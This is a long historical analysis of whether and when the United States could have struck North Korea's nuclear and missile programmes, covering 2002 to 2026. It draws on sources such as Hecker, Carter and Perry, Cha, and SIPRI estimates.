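According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency faxed North Korea on October 17 and 18 to ask about the uranium accusation and got no reply. On December 12 North Korea wrote that it would lift the freeze the next day because the United States had stopped supplying oil. On December 22 it began cutting the inspectors' seals and disabling their cameras, including those at the pond with the 8,000 rods. Over the next two days it did the same at the fuel fabrication plant and the reprocessing plant. It ordered the inspectors out on December 27.

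Until that week, two inspectors lived at Yongbyon and cameras monitored the rods around the clock, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Yousry Abushady, who ran the IAEA's work in North Korea, recalled that the authorities covered the cameras and turned them to the wall while the inspectors watched. The inspectors still took home the recordings from all 15 cameras.

While inspectors and cameras were beside the pond, other governments would have heard within a day or so if North Korea had started taking the fuel rods away. After the expulsion, analysts had only satellite pictures of the roof and of any trucks on the road when a satellite passed over, so a government considering a strike could no longer count on that warning. PBS (2002) quoted a statement by ElBaradei that the departure would "practically bring to an end our ability to monitor" the program. But the rods were still there,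 and if North Korea's later account of its schedule is true, the first two weeks of January 2003 were the last in which all of them lay in one known building. A strike in those weeks would not have killed foreign inspectors, since none were on the site, and the reactor was still cold.

On January 10 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. It argued that only one day remained of the notice period it had begun in 1993 and then suspended. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether this made the withdrawal valid. The withdrawal had less practical effect than the expulsion of the inspectors, who had already left Yongbyon. North Korea's UN ambassador said that the country had no intention of producing nuclear weapons. In talks that week with Bill Richardson, the governor of New Mexico, a North Korean diplomat assured him that the withdrawal was "just tactics"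 to improve their negotiating position. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council in February. In April the Council expressed "concern" and took no action.

### Fifty tonnes of fuel, thirty kilograms of plutonium

The best account of what happened to the rods is Hecker (2004), *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea*, his testimony to the US Senate about a trip that January. North Korean officials told him that workers had lifted the rods out of the pond in metal baskets, loaded them into shielded casks and trucked them daily to the reprocessing plant on the same site. They said operators there worked around the clock in four shifts, dissolving about 375 kilograms of uranium fuel a day, and finished all 50 tonnes between mid-January and the end of June 2003. They also said they had originally planned to store the plutonium as an oxide, but "hostile"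 American actions led them to turn it into metal, the form bomb makers want.

Hecker found that the locking plates an American team had installed over the canisters in the pond were gone, and that many canisters were open or missing. When he pointed out that some were still closed, his hosts let him choose one at random and open it underwater, and it was empty. He concluded that the rods were all gone from the pond. He could not rule out that they were stored somewhere else, but that would have been a serious health hazard, and the reprocessing plant was in good repair and its staff answered his chemistry questions well.

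He could not confirm that the plant had run in early 2003. According to the Arms Control Association, he said that even if the metal his hosts showed him was plutonium, it might have come from an older batch. He also told the North Koreans that he had seen evidence that they could make plutonium metal but none that they could build a weapon.

The rods contained an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. That is enough for three bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each, or six or seven at the US Department of Energy's figure of 4 kilograms. Before reprocessing, the plutonium was spread through 50 tonnes of radioactive metal that workers could move only in heavy casks. Afterward it took up less than two liters. Hecker's hosts carried a 200-gram sample of the metal into a conference room in a glass jar inside a wooden box. An air force could not have found the rest without a source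 inside the program.

In February, when news reports suggested that trucks were already moving the rods, Ashton Carter, Perry and Shalikashvili published *A Scary Thought* in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that for eight years the United States could have watched the plutonium at Yongbyon and, if necessary, "entombed" it with an air strike. They now feared that the trucks were taking it to one of the country's many caves. If the account Hecker heard is right, the trucks were going only a short distance, to a building that Pentagon planners had studied in 1994, and there was more time than the three men thought. If reprocessing went at a steady pace, about half the fuel would still have been at Yongbyon, unprocessed, when American troops took Baghdad in early April.

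Outsiders did not know that then. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), North Korea claimed in April that it had already finished extracting the plutonium, but few people believed it. It repeated the claim to the Bush administration in July. The CIA had estimated the pace reasonably well, projecting that North Korea could add five or six weapons by the middle of the year. But outsiders could not tell in any given week how much plutonium was in the pond, in the plant or already gone, so a president who ordered a strike in the spring would have had to guess how much of it he would hit.

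Some other targets had lost their value by then, including the larger reactor at Yongbyon. North Koreans said it had been within a year of completion in 1994. When Hecker drove past it, the concrete had cracked and the steel had corroded, and he judged it much more than a year from completion. The freeze had set that reactor back roughly as much as bombing would have. The small reactor restarted in February 2003 and made about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year.

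### What the Bush administration considered

Nothing in the public record suggests that the Bush administration came as close to a strike as the Pentagon's planning did in 1994. On January 6, 2003, Bush said the United States had "no intention of invading North Korea" and that diplomacy would resolve the matter. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2003* collects officials' comments to the press from those weeks. An official told the *Wall Street Journal* that even if Washington had to accept "a few more nuclear weapons", it would keep the North Koreans "in their box" and help bring about the end of the regime. Another said the administration did not want to bring North Korea before the Security Council too quickly, because the other members would have too many problems at once.

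A few politicians did raise the use of force. Senator John McCain said on January 5 that the options included "selective surgical strikes" of the kind Scowcroft had proposed in 1994. He called them the last resort and acknowledged the North Korean artillery near the border. But he argued that in a few years North Korea would have an arsenal and more choices of its own. This was the usual argument for a preventive strike, and it was stronger in January than it would be in July.

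South Korea was more firmly opposed to force than it had been in 1994. Roh Moo-hyun, who won the presidency in December 2002, wanted the United States to promise not to use force, according to one of his officials. He told reporters that the success of American policy was not a big deal to Americans but was a matter of life or death to South Koreans. In a Gallup poll that month, more than 53 percent of South Koreans said they disliked the United States, up from 15 percent in 1994. Ashton Carter told Frontline in March 2003 that an attack would need South Korean help, so force would not be realistic until the United States had tried diplomacy and failed. The administration had not yet started talks.

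Smith asked Thomas Hubbard, the American ambassador in Seoul, why the United States would go to war over Iraq and not North Korea. Hubbard said there was no "cookie-cutter approach" and that diplomacy could still work. But he added, "If they're determined to go nuclear, they're going to go nuclear," and said Washington would then have to deal with that.

The Iraq war explains some of this. It occupied senior officials and many of the forces that would have defended South Korea in a larger war. Ashton Carter worried that North Korea would "dash across the finish line" while Washington was busy. But even without Iraq, the artillery, Roh's opposition and the administration's inability to choose between bargaining and regime change would have made a strike on the pond in January a hard decision. The war probably did more to delay diplomacy than to prevent an attack.

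### "A point of no return"

Perry had begun the year fairly calm. In *The Crisis Last Time*, published in The New York Times on January 19, he and Ashton Carter wrote that the crisis could be managed. But they warned that North Korea was weeks away from having plutonium for about five bombs, and that it could move the plutonium anywhere once it had extracted it.

Soon afterward he told Smith he thought the United States had "months, not years" to solve the problem before it got to "a point of no return", by which he meant North Korea becoming "a major nuclear power". In another part of the interview, in Frontline's *What Is North Korea's Nuclear Capability?*, he said he expected that point to come around May. By then the plutonium could have left Yongbyon, "moved we know not where", and North Korea might have six or seven bombs by the end of the year.

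He had to explain why this mattered even though North Korea might have had one or two bombs since about 1990. He said those concerned him too, but a country with one or two bombs has to hold on to them. With six or seven, he said, it can test one, sell one or two and still have enough left to threaten South Korea, Japan and the United States.

In July, after North Korea announced that it had finished extracting the plutonium, Perry told the *Washington Post* that the administration was losing control and that the two countries were drifting toward war, perhaps that year. The *Independent* wrote that Bush seemed closer to choosing between direct talks and faster planning for a strike, but he chose neither. Six-country talks hosted by China opened in Beijing that August.

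Perry was about right on the plutonium but wrong on the war. If North Korea's account is accurate, he missed the end of the reprocessing by only a month or two. Nobody can check his forecast of six or seven bombs by December 2003, but the poor result of the 2006 test suggests that turning the metal into working weapons took longer than he expected. His "point of no return" is a fair description of what happened at Yongbyon as far as air strikes were concerned. After June 2003 a strike could still destroy the reactor, the reprocessing plant and a few kilograms of newly made plutonium, but not the 25 to 30 kilograms that mattered most. North Korea may already have kept a smaller amount of plutonium, from 1989, out of reach of inspectors and bombers.

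North Korean officials still acted as if they were in danger. Kim Gye Gwan told Hecker's group in January 2004 that he feared Washington would use their findings as a pretext to attack. He asked whether the United States would hold back if it decided that finishing the reprocessing, or using the plutonium for weapons, had crossed a red line. Part of this may have been for show, since he also boasted that the arsenal could grow while Washington delayed, but his question suggests that the government did not believe a few bombs made it safe.

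A deal was also harder to reach, because any new freeze would have to begin with a declaration of how much plutonium North Korea had. The Nautilus Institute's *Getting Back to Go* (2003) warned that it might be difficult or impossible to recreate the situation of late 2002, because no one outside North Korea could confirm what had happened since the inspectors left. In September 2005 the six governments issued a joint statement in which North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear program in return for economic aid and security guarantees, but the talks collapsed within months.

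### The missile on the launch pad

By the spring of 2006, North Korea was preparing to launch a Taepodong missile from a fixed pad, which gave the United States a new, visible target. Some experts thought the missile could reach the United States. North Korea had tested an earlier long-range missile over Japan in 1998 and then agreed to stop such tests. On June 22, with fueling reportedly almost finished, Carter and Perry (2006) proposed in the *Washington Post* article *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy* that the United States destroy the missile before launch.

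Carter and Perry's plan used one weapon, such as a submarine-launched cruise missile with a high-explosive warhead. A fueled, thin-skinned rocket several stories tall would probably explode when hit, with no damage beyond the launch tower. The United States would first demand that North Korea drain the fuel and return the missile to its warehouse. If North Korea refused, it could move its people away but could not defend the missile. Carter and Perry did not want to wait and shoot the missile down in flight. North Korean engineers would already have their flight data by then, the trajectory might not pass within reach of the American interceptors, and the interceptors had an uneven record in tests.

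Carter and Perry also wanted to deny North Korea a reliable missile design. Once it had one, it could build many missiles and keep them in tunnels, where American strikes could not easily reach them. They had seen North Korea move its plutonium out of easy reach three years earlier, but the missile on the launch pad was still in the open, where the United States could strike it.

The proposal depended on a prediction that North Korea would probably threaten all-out war but not carry out the threat. They argued that an invasion of the South would end Kim Jong Il's rule within weeks, and that he knew it. They also thought he would have little reason to attack South Korea, which had been working for better relations and would openly oppose the American strike. They predicted that Seoul would "vigorously oppose" the ultimatum, so the plan used no South Korean forces or territory. As a precaution,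 the United States would send more air and naval forces to the region when it issued the ultimatum.

Critics, including some in the Bush administration, called the proposal too risky. Vice President Cheney told CNN that anyone launching strikes on another country had better be prepared to fire more than one shot. He had a point, because Carter and Perry's plan relied on North Korea stopping after the first exchange. Perry had held back the Yongbyon strike in 1994 for much the same reason. The 2006 target was much smaller and the strike would kill almost nobody, so a lower estimate of the risk was reasonable. But Carter and Perry themselves estimated that North Korea now had enough new plutonium for six to eight bombs, so if they were wrong, the war could be worse than one in 1994. As in 1994, sending reinforcements might also lead North Korea to attack first.

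It is also unclear what one strike would have achieved. North Korea could have built another missile and hidden it for longer. Carter and Perry later advised the government to destroy every further test missile of the type. That policy meant repeated attacks, and it depended on North Korea responding to each one with the restraint they had forecast.

North Korea launched the missile on July 4, American time, and it failed. Four days later, Carter and Perry answered their critics in *Time* with *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles*. They wrote that even a failed launch gives engineers data, and that North Korea had crossed another line the United States and its partners had drawn. If Washington was ever going to defend such a line, they argued, a preemptive strike was "the least provocative way to do it", and the next time would be riskier. They said North Korea cultivated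 the impression that it would lash out at any attack, but its leaders were "not suicidal". They also wanted China and South Korea to impose economic penalties.

Despite the title, the strike they proposed was preventive, because the missile on the pad was a test vehicle and nobody thought North Korea was about to attack with it. They harshly criticized the administration for invading Iraq over a threat that the intelligence had shown to be much smaller than North Korea's, and that later proved smaller still. Their forecast was never tested, so it is impossible to know whether North Korea would have backed down. They also predicted that an unopposed launch would embolden North Korea. It exploded a nuclear device three months after the launch, which fits the prediction, but the material for the device had been ready for three years.

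### The first test

On October 9, 2006, North Korea exploded a nuclear device in a tunnel at Punggye-ri, in the mountains of the northeast. A week later the office of the US director of national intelligence said air samples had confirmed a nuclear explosion, with a yield of less than a kiloton. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15. Thorne Lay, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, said in a news release quoted by Asia Times that the earliest North Korean tests were so small that they "looked like they didn't work very well."

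Outsiders estimate the yields mainly from earthquake sensors. The same explosion shakes the ground differently depending on the surrounding rock and how deep it is buried, so estimates for one test can differ by a factor of two or more. Voytan, Lay and colleagues (2019) modeled all six North Korean tests together and estimated the largest, in 2017, at around 250 kilotons, within a range of 148 to 328. That is well above the US intelligence estimate of 140 kilotons, according to Defense One's *North Korea's Nuclear Bomb Is Much Bigger than Previously Thought* (2019).

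| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| October 9, 2006 | about 1 or less |
| May 25, 2009 | a few |
| February 12, 2013 | roughly 10 |
| January 6, 2016 | roughly 10 |
| September 9, 2016 | about 20 |
| September 3, 2017 | about 250 |

The Security Council imposed sanctions on October 14, five days after the first test. It demanded that North Korea stop pursuing weapons of mass destruction, return to the NPT and accept inspections. The resolution cited the article of the UN Charter that covers measures short of armed force, so it gave no government a legal basis for an attack.

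American warnings also changed. In 2003 Hubbard called nuclear weapons in North Korea "unacceptable and intolerable", and Ashton Carter said that no American government could tolerate them. On the day of the test, Bush said that the United States would regard any transfer of nuclear weapons or material to other states or groups as a grave threat, and would hold North Korea fully accountable for the consequences. He promised diplomacy on the weapons themselves and reaffirmed American commitments to defend South Korea and Japan. He did not accept North Korea as a nuclear power, but he threatened consequences only for transferring weapons or material, not for having them.

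The new line was hard to enforce. Ashton Carter had told Frontline in 2003 that nobody could put a "hermetic seal" around North Korea that would stop a small piece of plutonium from getting out. The United States could not find the plutonium to bomb it, so it could not easily monitor whether the material stayed in the country. The warning relied on North Korea believing that the United States could trace the material after it was used or found.

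### How much the test changed

The October 9 test changed less for an attacker than the six months at the reprocessing plant had, because the United States did not know where most of North Korea's plutonium was either before it or after it. The low yield was mildly encouraging, since it suggested that North Korea did not yet have a reliable weapon, let alone one that a missile could carry.

The October 2006 test removed the doubt about whether North Korea could build a bomb. Pollack notes that American intelligence agencies said in the 1990s that the country had enough plutonium for one or two weapons, said in late 2001 that it had produced one or possibly two, and returned to the weaker claim in January 2003. Few people believed North Korea's reprocessing announcement that April. After the test, no adviser could tell a president that North Korea might be bluffing, and anyone proposing a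 strike had to allow for the possibility of a nuclear reply, however crude. Hymans's preference for the first test as the marker of a nuclear state makes sense here, because other governments could no longer claim to doubt that North Korea had built a bomb.

Force could still have limited the arsenal, because Yongbyon was the only known source of new plutonium and bombing its reactor and reprocessing plant would have stopped production. The Bush administration stopped production by negotiation instead. In February 2007, four months after the test, North Korea agreed to shut and seal the site, and in July IAEA inspectors confirmed the shutdown. The inspectors stayed until April 2009. They could count everything at Yongbyon, but North Korea did not have to show them the plutonium it had removed in 2003. Hecker's hosts told him that work on the centrifuge halls he saw in 2010 had begun the month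 the inspectors left.

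## 2017: long-range missiles and the debate over a limited strike

North Korea had tested five nuclear devices by the start of 2017, yet American officials and senators talked about bombing it more openly that year than at any time since 1994. They were newly worried about the range of its missiles. Until then its bombs had mainly threatened South Korea and Japan, but now it looked close to being able to hit American cities.

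### Missiles that could reach the United States

Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in December 2011, tested missiles far more often than his father or grandfather had. *The North Korean Nuclear Challenge* (McInnis, Feickert and colleagues, 2017), a Congressional Research Service study, counts 116 ballistic missile launches from April 1984 to the autumn of 2017, 85 of them under Kim Jong Un. Shortly before Donald Trump took office, a commentator for the Carnegie Endowment (2016) predicted that the "real moment of truth" would come when Washington saw North Korea preparing to test a true intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The commentator thought that this could happen in 2017 and that an American attack would be folly.

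North Korea launched its first ICBM on July 4, 2017, and another later that month. It fired them almost straight up so that they came down in the sea nearby, and analysts worked out how far they would go on a flatter path. On September 3 it carried out its sixth and largest nuclear test and described the device as a hydrogen bomb small enough for its long-range missiles. On November 28 a larger missile, the Hwasong-15, climbed almost 4,500 kilometers. According to Hecker and Serbin, the US government and independent analysts quickly judged that it could reach the entire United States. But a warhead would also need a protective shell, or re-entry vehicle, to survive falling back into the atmosphere at an ICBM's speed, and North Korea had not shown one that worked.

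In August 2017 the Security Council banned exports of North Korean coal, iron and other commodities. Trump said that further North Korean threats would be met with "fire and fury". Within hours, North Korea said it might fire four missiles into the ocean near Guam, the American territory from which bombers fly over Korea. Trump tweeted that military solutions were "locked and loaded". In September he told the UN General Assembly that if the United States had to defend itself or its allies, it would have no choice but to "totally destroy" North Korea. Taken literally, Trump's threats were deterrent, since he said he would act only if North Korea did something first. But his advisers were also discussing whether to strike before it did anything.

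The American journalist Evan Osnos was in Pyongyang during the Guam dispute. In *The Risk of Nuclear War with North Korea* (2017), he reports asking his Foreign Ministry guide whether North Korea would fire the missiles. The guide said it depended on whether the United States sent another aircraft such as a B-1B bomber over the peninsula. Osnos asked if Washington knew that. "We haven't told them!" the guide said, though he thought it should have been obvious. A few days later, Trump praised Kim for a wise decision, though Kim had only said he would watch American behavior a little longer.

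### What a "bloody nose" was for

Britain's *Daily Telegraph* reported in December 2017 that possible targets of the limited "bloody nose" strike included a launch site and a weapons stockpile. McInnis and colleagues describe seven military options, ranging from leaving American forces as they were to overthrowing the government. The option closest to a bloody nose strike is an attack on ICBM facilities and launch pads.

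The strike's supporters hoped the shock would convince Kim Jong Un that the United States was willing to use force, and that he would then stop testing or agree to negotiate away his weapons. They did not expect it to disarm North Korea. The strike would have done little lasting damage, so it could succeed only by coercing Kim. The 1994 plan, by contrast, would have stopped plutonium production whatever Kim Il Sung thought.

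By 2017 few people could propose anything more decisive short of a full war. Osnos put the arsenal at twenty to sixty usable warheads in an unknown number of places, many of them underground. North Korea had also developed mobile launchers and solid-fuel missiles, which crews can roll out and fire with much less warning than the rocket that Carter and Perry wanted to destroy on its pad in 2006. Some people still advocated force after the nuclear tests, but they could promise less as the arsenal grew.

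### The case for striking

H. R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser, doubted that the United States could deter North Korea as it had deterred the Soviet Union. He told Osnos that North Korea intended to blackmail the United States into abandoning South Korea, which might lead to a second Korean War. He also said North Korea had sold or shared almost every capability it had developed, including chemical weapons and a nuclear reactor, and that other governments would notice if it built a bomb without being punished.

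A senior official who spoke to Osnos anonymously compared Kim with Saddam Hussein, who in 2003 had bad information and doubted that the United States would invade. "Saddam Hussein was not suicidal, but he committed suicide," the official said. The official also thought dictators can persuade themselves that a nuclear weapon makes them invincible and leaves them free to attack their neighbors by other means.

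Supporters of a strike also thought time was short. American officials expected North Korea to be able to hit the continental United States with a nuclear missile sometime in 2018. After that, an attack on North Korea would put American cities at risk as well as Seoul and Tokyo. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in July 2017 that it was unimaginable to let North Korea become able to land a nuclear weapon on Denver. John McCain had made a similar argument in 2003. Waiting did make an attack more dangerous in both cases, but that is a reason to attack only if the attack can prevent what the government fears.

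John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, made the legal argument for a strike in *The Legal Case for Striking North Korea First*, which The Wall Street Journal published in February 2018. Lawyers often trace the modern rule on preemption to the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed on the American side of the Niagara River in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that such an attack required a need for self-defense so immediate that it left no time to deliberate. Bolton argued that Webster's standard, written in the age of steam, was out of date. A missile can cross the Pacific in about half an hour, and American intelligence on North Korea had so many gaps that Washington might not see an attack coming. He concluded that the threat was already imminent and that the United States should not wait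 until the last minute. He cited Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 as precedents.

Bolton is right that warning times are shorter than they were in 1837, but his argument would let a state attack a rival that could strike at short notice, even with no sign that the rival was preparing to. Almost any preventive strike on a nuclear-armed state would then count as preemptive. North Korea would also have a case for striking first, since American missiles can reach it just as quickly. A Foreign Ministry official made a similar point to Osnos, saying that the United States was not the only country that could wage a preventive war. The Israeli precedents give Bolton little support, because neither Iraq nor Syria had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. His argument also addresses only whether a strike would be lawful, and most opponents were more worried about what would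 happen afterward.

The threat was also less immediate than he suggested. According to the Carnegie Endowment's news digest of February 1, 2018, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had just said that North Korea had not demonstrated all the parts of an ICBM, including a re-entry vehicle that could survive. Defense Secretary James Mattis had judged in December that the country's ICBM was not an imminent threat to the United States.

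### Victor Cha's objections

Victor Cha, a Georgetown professor who had been George W. Bush's lead adviser on Korea, was expected to become Trump's ambassador to Seoul. The American Conservative's *Cha and the Insane Plan to Give North Korea a ‘Bloody Nose’* quotes a press report that he privately disagreed with the administration's North Korea policy in late December and that the White House dropped him. On January 30, 2018, he explained his objections in the Washington Post.

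In *Giving North Korea a 'bloody nose' carries a huge risk to Americans*, Cha (2018) agreed with the strike's supporters about most of the threat. He expected North Korea to try to blackmail the United States and to sell weapons. But he thought even a large strike would only delay the program, because much of it was in deep, unknown places that bunker-busting bombs could not reach. He also thought a strike would make proliferation worse, because North Korea, which had sold technology for money, might then arm America's enemies out of revenge.

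Senator Lindsey Graham had said that Trump was prepared to strike because the casualties would be "over there". Cha countered that about 230,000 Americans were in South Korea on any given day, and another 90,000 or so in Japan. Nobody could evacuate that many people under artillery and missile fire, and those in South Korea had little protection against the shells.

Cha's alternative was long-term pressure. The United States would tighten sanctions, strengthen missile defense and other military cooperation with South Korea and Japan, and organize ships around North Korea to intercept nuclear goods leaving it. It would also keep preparing for war in case North Korea attacked first. He believed this would bring much the same benefits as a strike without the risk. That was optimistic, since years of sanctions had not stopped the program, but if the pressure failed, the United States would still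 have the options it started with.

### Too reckless to deter, but too careful to retaliate

Cha's best-known objection is that the case for a limited strike depends on two assumptions about Kim that are hard to reconcile. The first is that threats of destruction can't stop him from using, selling or exploiting his weapons, because otherwise the United States could deter him without bombing anything. The second is that such threats would stop him from retaliating after a strike, because otherwise the strike could start a nuclear war. Cha added that if Kim is impulsive and close to irrational, the United States can't expect to control escalation, which depends on the other side reading its signals correctly.

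This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Kim is crazy. It is a weaker answer to the official who compared him with Saddam, and who believed that Kim wants to survive but misjudges what the United States will do. A strike might correct that mistake and give him good reason to hold back. But a badly informed leader would have to understand within hours that the bombs were the whole attack and not the start of an invasion. The Guam episode suggests how easily that could go wrong. Many analysts cited by McInnis and colleagues feared that North Korea might launch first, possibly with nuclear weapons, if it thought an American attack was imminent.

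Another possible defense is that Kim takes small risks but not enormous ones. He might bully South Korea or sell a reactor but still not choose a war that would end his rule. In 2010, for example, North Korea sank a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors, and shelled an island, and Seoul did not retaliate. Van Jackson, a former Pentagon official, told Osnos that North Korea uses violence but avoids escalation. But a government like that might well answer a small strike with a small one, such as another attack on a ship, and Trump would then have to accept it or hit back harder. If Kim avoids large risks, he is also unlikely to fire a nuclear missile at the United States, the danger Dunford had described.

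Opponents of the strike face a similar puzzle. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, thought the United States could rely on traditional deterrence, which assumes that Kim wants to survive. If he does, opponents have to explain why he would respond to a strike by starting a war he was sure to lose. One answer is that deterrence works partly because he expects to survive if he holds back, and he would have less reason to expect that after an American attack. He might even see nuclear use as his best chance. According to Osnos, American strategists assumed that in a nuclear war North Korea would first hit an American base in Japan or Guam, believing that Washington would then stop rather than risk an attack on its mainland.

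Nobody can say how likely Kim was to retaliate, but Cha and Rice did not have to show that he certainly would. A strike might have brought a delay and perhaps a more cautious Kim, but it could also have started a war that might go nuclear, so even a modest chance of retaliation meant it was not worth the risk. Carter and Perry's 2006 proposal was also risky, but it at least consistently assumed that North Korea's leaders wanted to survive.

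### Estimates of the cost

In the autumn of 2017 two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ruben Gallego, asked the Pentagon what a war would involve. Rear Admiral Michael Dumont replied for the Joint Staff on October 27. He wrote that the only way to "locate and destroy – with complete certainty" every part of North Korea's nuclear weapons programs was a ground invasion (The Japan Times, 2017). He gave few details outside a classified briefing. According to FBC News, he said it would be extremely difficult to calculate "even the roughest" casualty figures, and that North Korea might launch a nuclear counterattack during the invasion.

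The phrase "with complete certainty" limits Dumont's claim. He did not say that air strikes would fail to destroy most of the arsenal, and he gave no figure for how much they could destroy. Sixteen members of Congress who were military veterans dropped the qualification in their response, *Rep Lieu Leads 16 Veteran Member Statement on Dangers of Ground Invasion* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2017). They wrote that an invasion was the only way to destroy the arsenal and that it could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions in the first few days. Dumont gave neither casualty figure. Still, destroying most of the arsenal would be less reassuring than it sounds, because for a country worried about nuclear retaliation, a strike that misses a few warheads is not much better than one that misses many.

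An invasion would have meant a very large war. McInnis and colleagues cite a South Korean defense paper that allows for up to 690,000 American reinforcements in a war, on top of the 28,500 American troops already in South Korea. They also give the most widely quoted casualty range of the year, between 30,000 and 300,000 dead in the first days if North Korea used only conventional weapons. The estimate is partly based on a claim that North Korean artillery could fire 10,000 rounds a minute at Seoul. They say most analysts did not expect North Korea to limit itself to conventional weapons, and that deaths would be much higher if it didn't.

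The range is less reliable than its official source suggests. It comes from a review of published estimates, many of them in newspapers and magazines, and The Dupuy Institute's *The CRS Casualty Estimates* (2017) says the CRS researchers do not appear to have done any analysis of their own. The researchers note that some of the estimates allow for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the upper end may not reflect a purely conventional war. The lower end matches the Nautilus Institute's figure for guns firing into Seoul, and the Nautilus study is among those they reviewed. The range therefore shows how much published guesses differed, and a president could not have used it to tell whether a strike would lead to 30,000 deaths or 300,000.

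The most detailed public estimate of casualties in a nuclear war was Michael Zagurek's *A Hypothetical Nuclear Attack on Seoul and Tokyo*, which the US-Korea Institute at Johns Hopkins University published in October 2017. He supposed that North Korea fired its arsenal at the two cities and varied the power of the warheads and the share that got through and exploded. With warheads of the size he thought North Korea had fielded, he estimated up to 2.1 million dead and 7.7 million injured. The estimate doesn't measure how likely Kim was to fire the weapons, and McInnis and colleagues, who cite the paper, warn that such figures are speculative. Even so, his estimate shows how much more destructive a war could be than in 1994.

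### How close it came

Former CIA analysts wrote in an early 2018 commentary for Brookings, an American research institute, that the United States and North Korea were closer to war than at any time since 1994. Hecker and Serbin write that the two countries "nearly stumbled" into a nuclear confrontation. Cha's removal was the clearest public sign that a strike had support inside the administration, and Kim Rahn (2018) interpreted it that way in *US serious about precision strike on N. Korea*, a report in The Korea Times.

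The evidence that Trump came close to ordering a strike is much weaker. Dunford said in August that Trump had told the military to develop credible options, which Dunford called "horrible", according to NK News' *Military options on North Korea “horrible” but necessary*. But militaries prepare many plans that presidents never use. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist until that month, had told an interviewer that there was no military solution. In February 2018 Susan Thornton, the senior State Department official for East Asia, told senators that the administration had no "bloody nose" strategy. She had an obvious reason to play down any such strategy, though no public record shows she was wrong. No known account describes a meeting at which Trump turned down a strike that was ready for his approval.

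A misunderstanding may have been the greater danger. In *Fear* (2018), the journalist Bob Woodward reports that Trump wanted to announce on Twitter that he was withdrawing the families of American troops from South Korea. A North Korean official had sent word that his government would see such an evacuation as a sign of imminent attack. Trump did not send the tweet. Woodward relies on anonymous sources, so the details are hard to check, but American officials had the same worry about an evacuation in 1994.

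South Korea also had a say. Most South Koreans opposed a strike. McInnis and colleagues note that South Koreans had lived under the threat of North Korean artillery for decades, so a nuclear missile that could reach Chicago changed less for them than for Americans. President Moon Jae-in said publicly in August 2017 that nobody should take military action on the peninsula without South Korea's consent. Unlike Kim Young-sam in 1994, he was eager for talks with the North.

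### Singapore and Hanoi

Moon got his opening from the Winter Olympics, which South Korea hosted in February 2018. Kim sent athletes and his sister, the United States and South Korea postponed military exercises, and North Korea stopped testing. Trump still threatened on February 23 to move to a "phase two" that could be "very unfortunate for the world" if sanctions failed. Two weeks later, South Korean envoys brought him an invitation from Kim. He accepted, which surprised his own staff, according to Cha and Katz in *The Right Way to Coerce North Korea*. Bolton became national security adviser in April, as the president was losing interest in the policy Bolton had defended.

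Trump and Kim met in Singapore on June 12, 2018, the first meeting between a sitting American president and a North Korean leader. In a short joint statement, Trump offered security guarantees and Kim promised to work toward the "complete denuclearization" of the peninsula. The statement did not define the phrase, set a date or provide for inspections. Trump then announced he would suspend large exercises with South Korea.

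The two leaders met again in Hanoi on February 27 and 28, 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the facilities at Yongbyon, which the Pentagon had planned to bomb in 1994, if the United States supported lifting the main UN sanctions imposed since 2016. Trump wanted more in return, including other sites where American officials believed North Korea was enriching uranium, and he left without an agreement. The National Interest's *The Hidden Components of the North Korean Military Challenge* (2019) described the two sides as far apart on the details of a deal.

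Kim announced that his nuclear force was complete after the November 2017 launch, before he turned to diplomacy. Trump's supporters could still say that his threats brought Kim to the table, and the sanctions probably did hurt, but in April 2018 Kim said he no longer needed nuclear or long-range missile tests. He may have been exaggerating, since he still had not shown a working re-entry vehicle, but by the time he went to Singapore he had a hydrogen bomb and an ICBM, neither of which he had a year earlier. Trump and Kim met briefly at the border between the two Koreas in June 2019, and talks between their officials broke down that October.

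## 2018 to 2026: an arsenal of about sixty warheads

After the talks with Trump collapsed in 2019, North Korea kept building warheads. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put the arsenal at 20 to 30 warheads at the start of 2019 and about 60 in January 2026, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Trump zvažoval nečekané ústupky. Kim mu ani nezvedl telefon*. In 1994 the Pentagon planned to hit a few buildings at one site. An attacker today would have to find the warheads, the missiles that carry them and several enrichment plants. It would also have to allow for nuclear retaliation even if it killed Kim Jong Un in the first minutes.

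### How many warheads

SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that North Korea has "possibly assembled" around 60 warheads, has enough fissile material for at least 30 more, and is speeding up production. Other estimates are higher. Han's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) gives 60 to 100 weapons, and South Korea's defense ministry gives 80 to 120, according to iDNES.cz's *Kim si prohlédl zařízení na výrobu jaderného materiálu. Chce rozšířit arzenál*. The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Adding the warheads North Korea could build to those it may have already built would bring SIPRI's total to at least 90, which is within both of the other ranges.

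No inspector has worked in North Korea since 2009, so all these figures rest on guesses about how much material the plants have made. The uncertainty is clear from Han's forecast. He thinks North Korea can make enough material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year, depending on their design and how it divides the material among them. Even seven a year would be faster than the average of four to six new warheads a year since 2019 that SIPRI's figures imply.

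The difference between 60 and 120 warheads matters a great deal to anyone trying to disarm North Korea, because an air force that destroyed 60 would not know whether any remained. It matters little for deterrence, since either arsenal could destroy Seoul and Tokyo.

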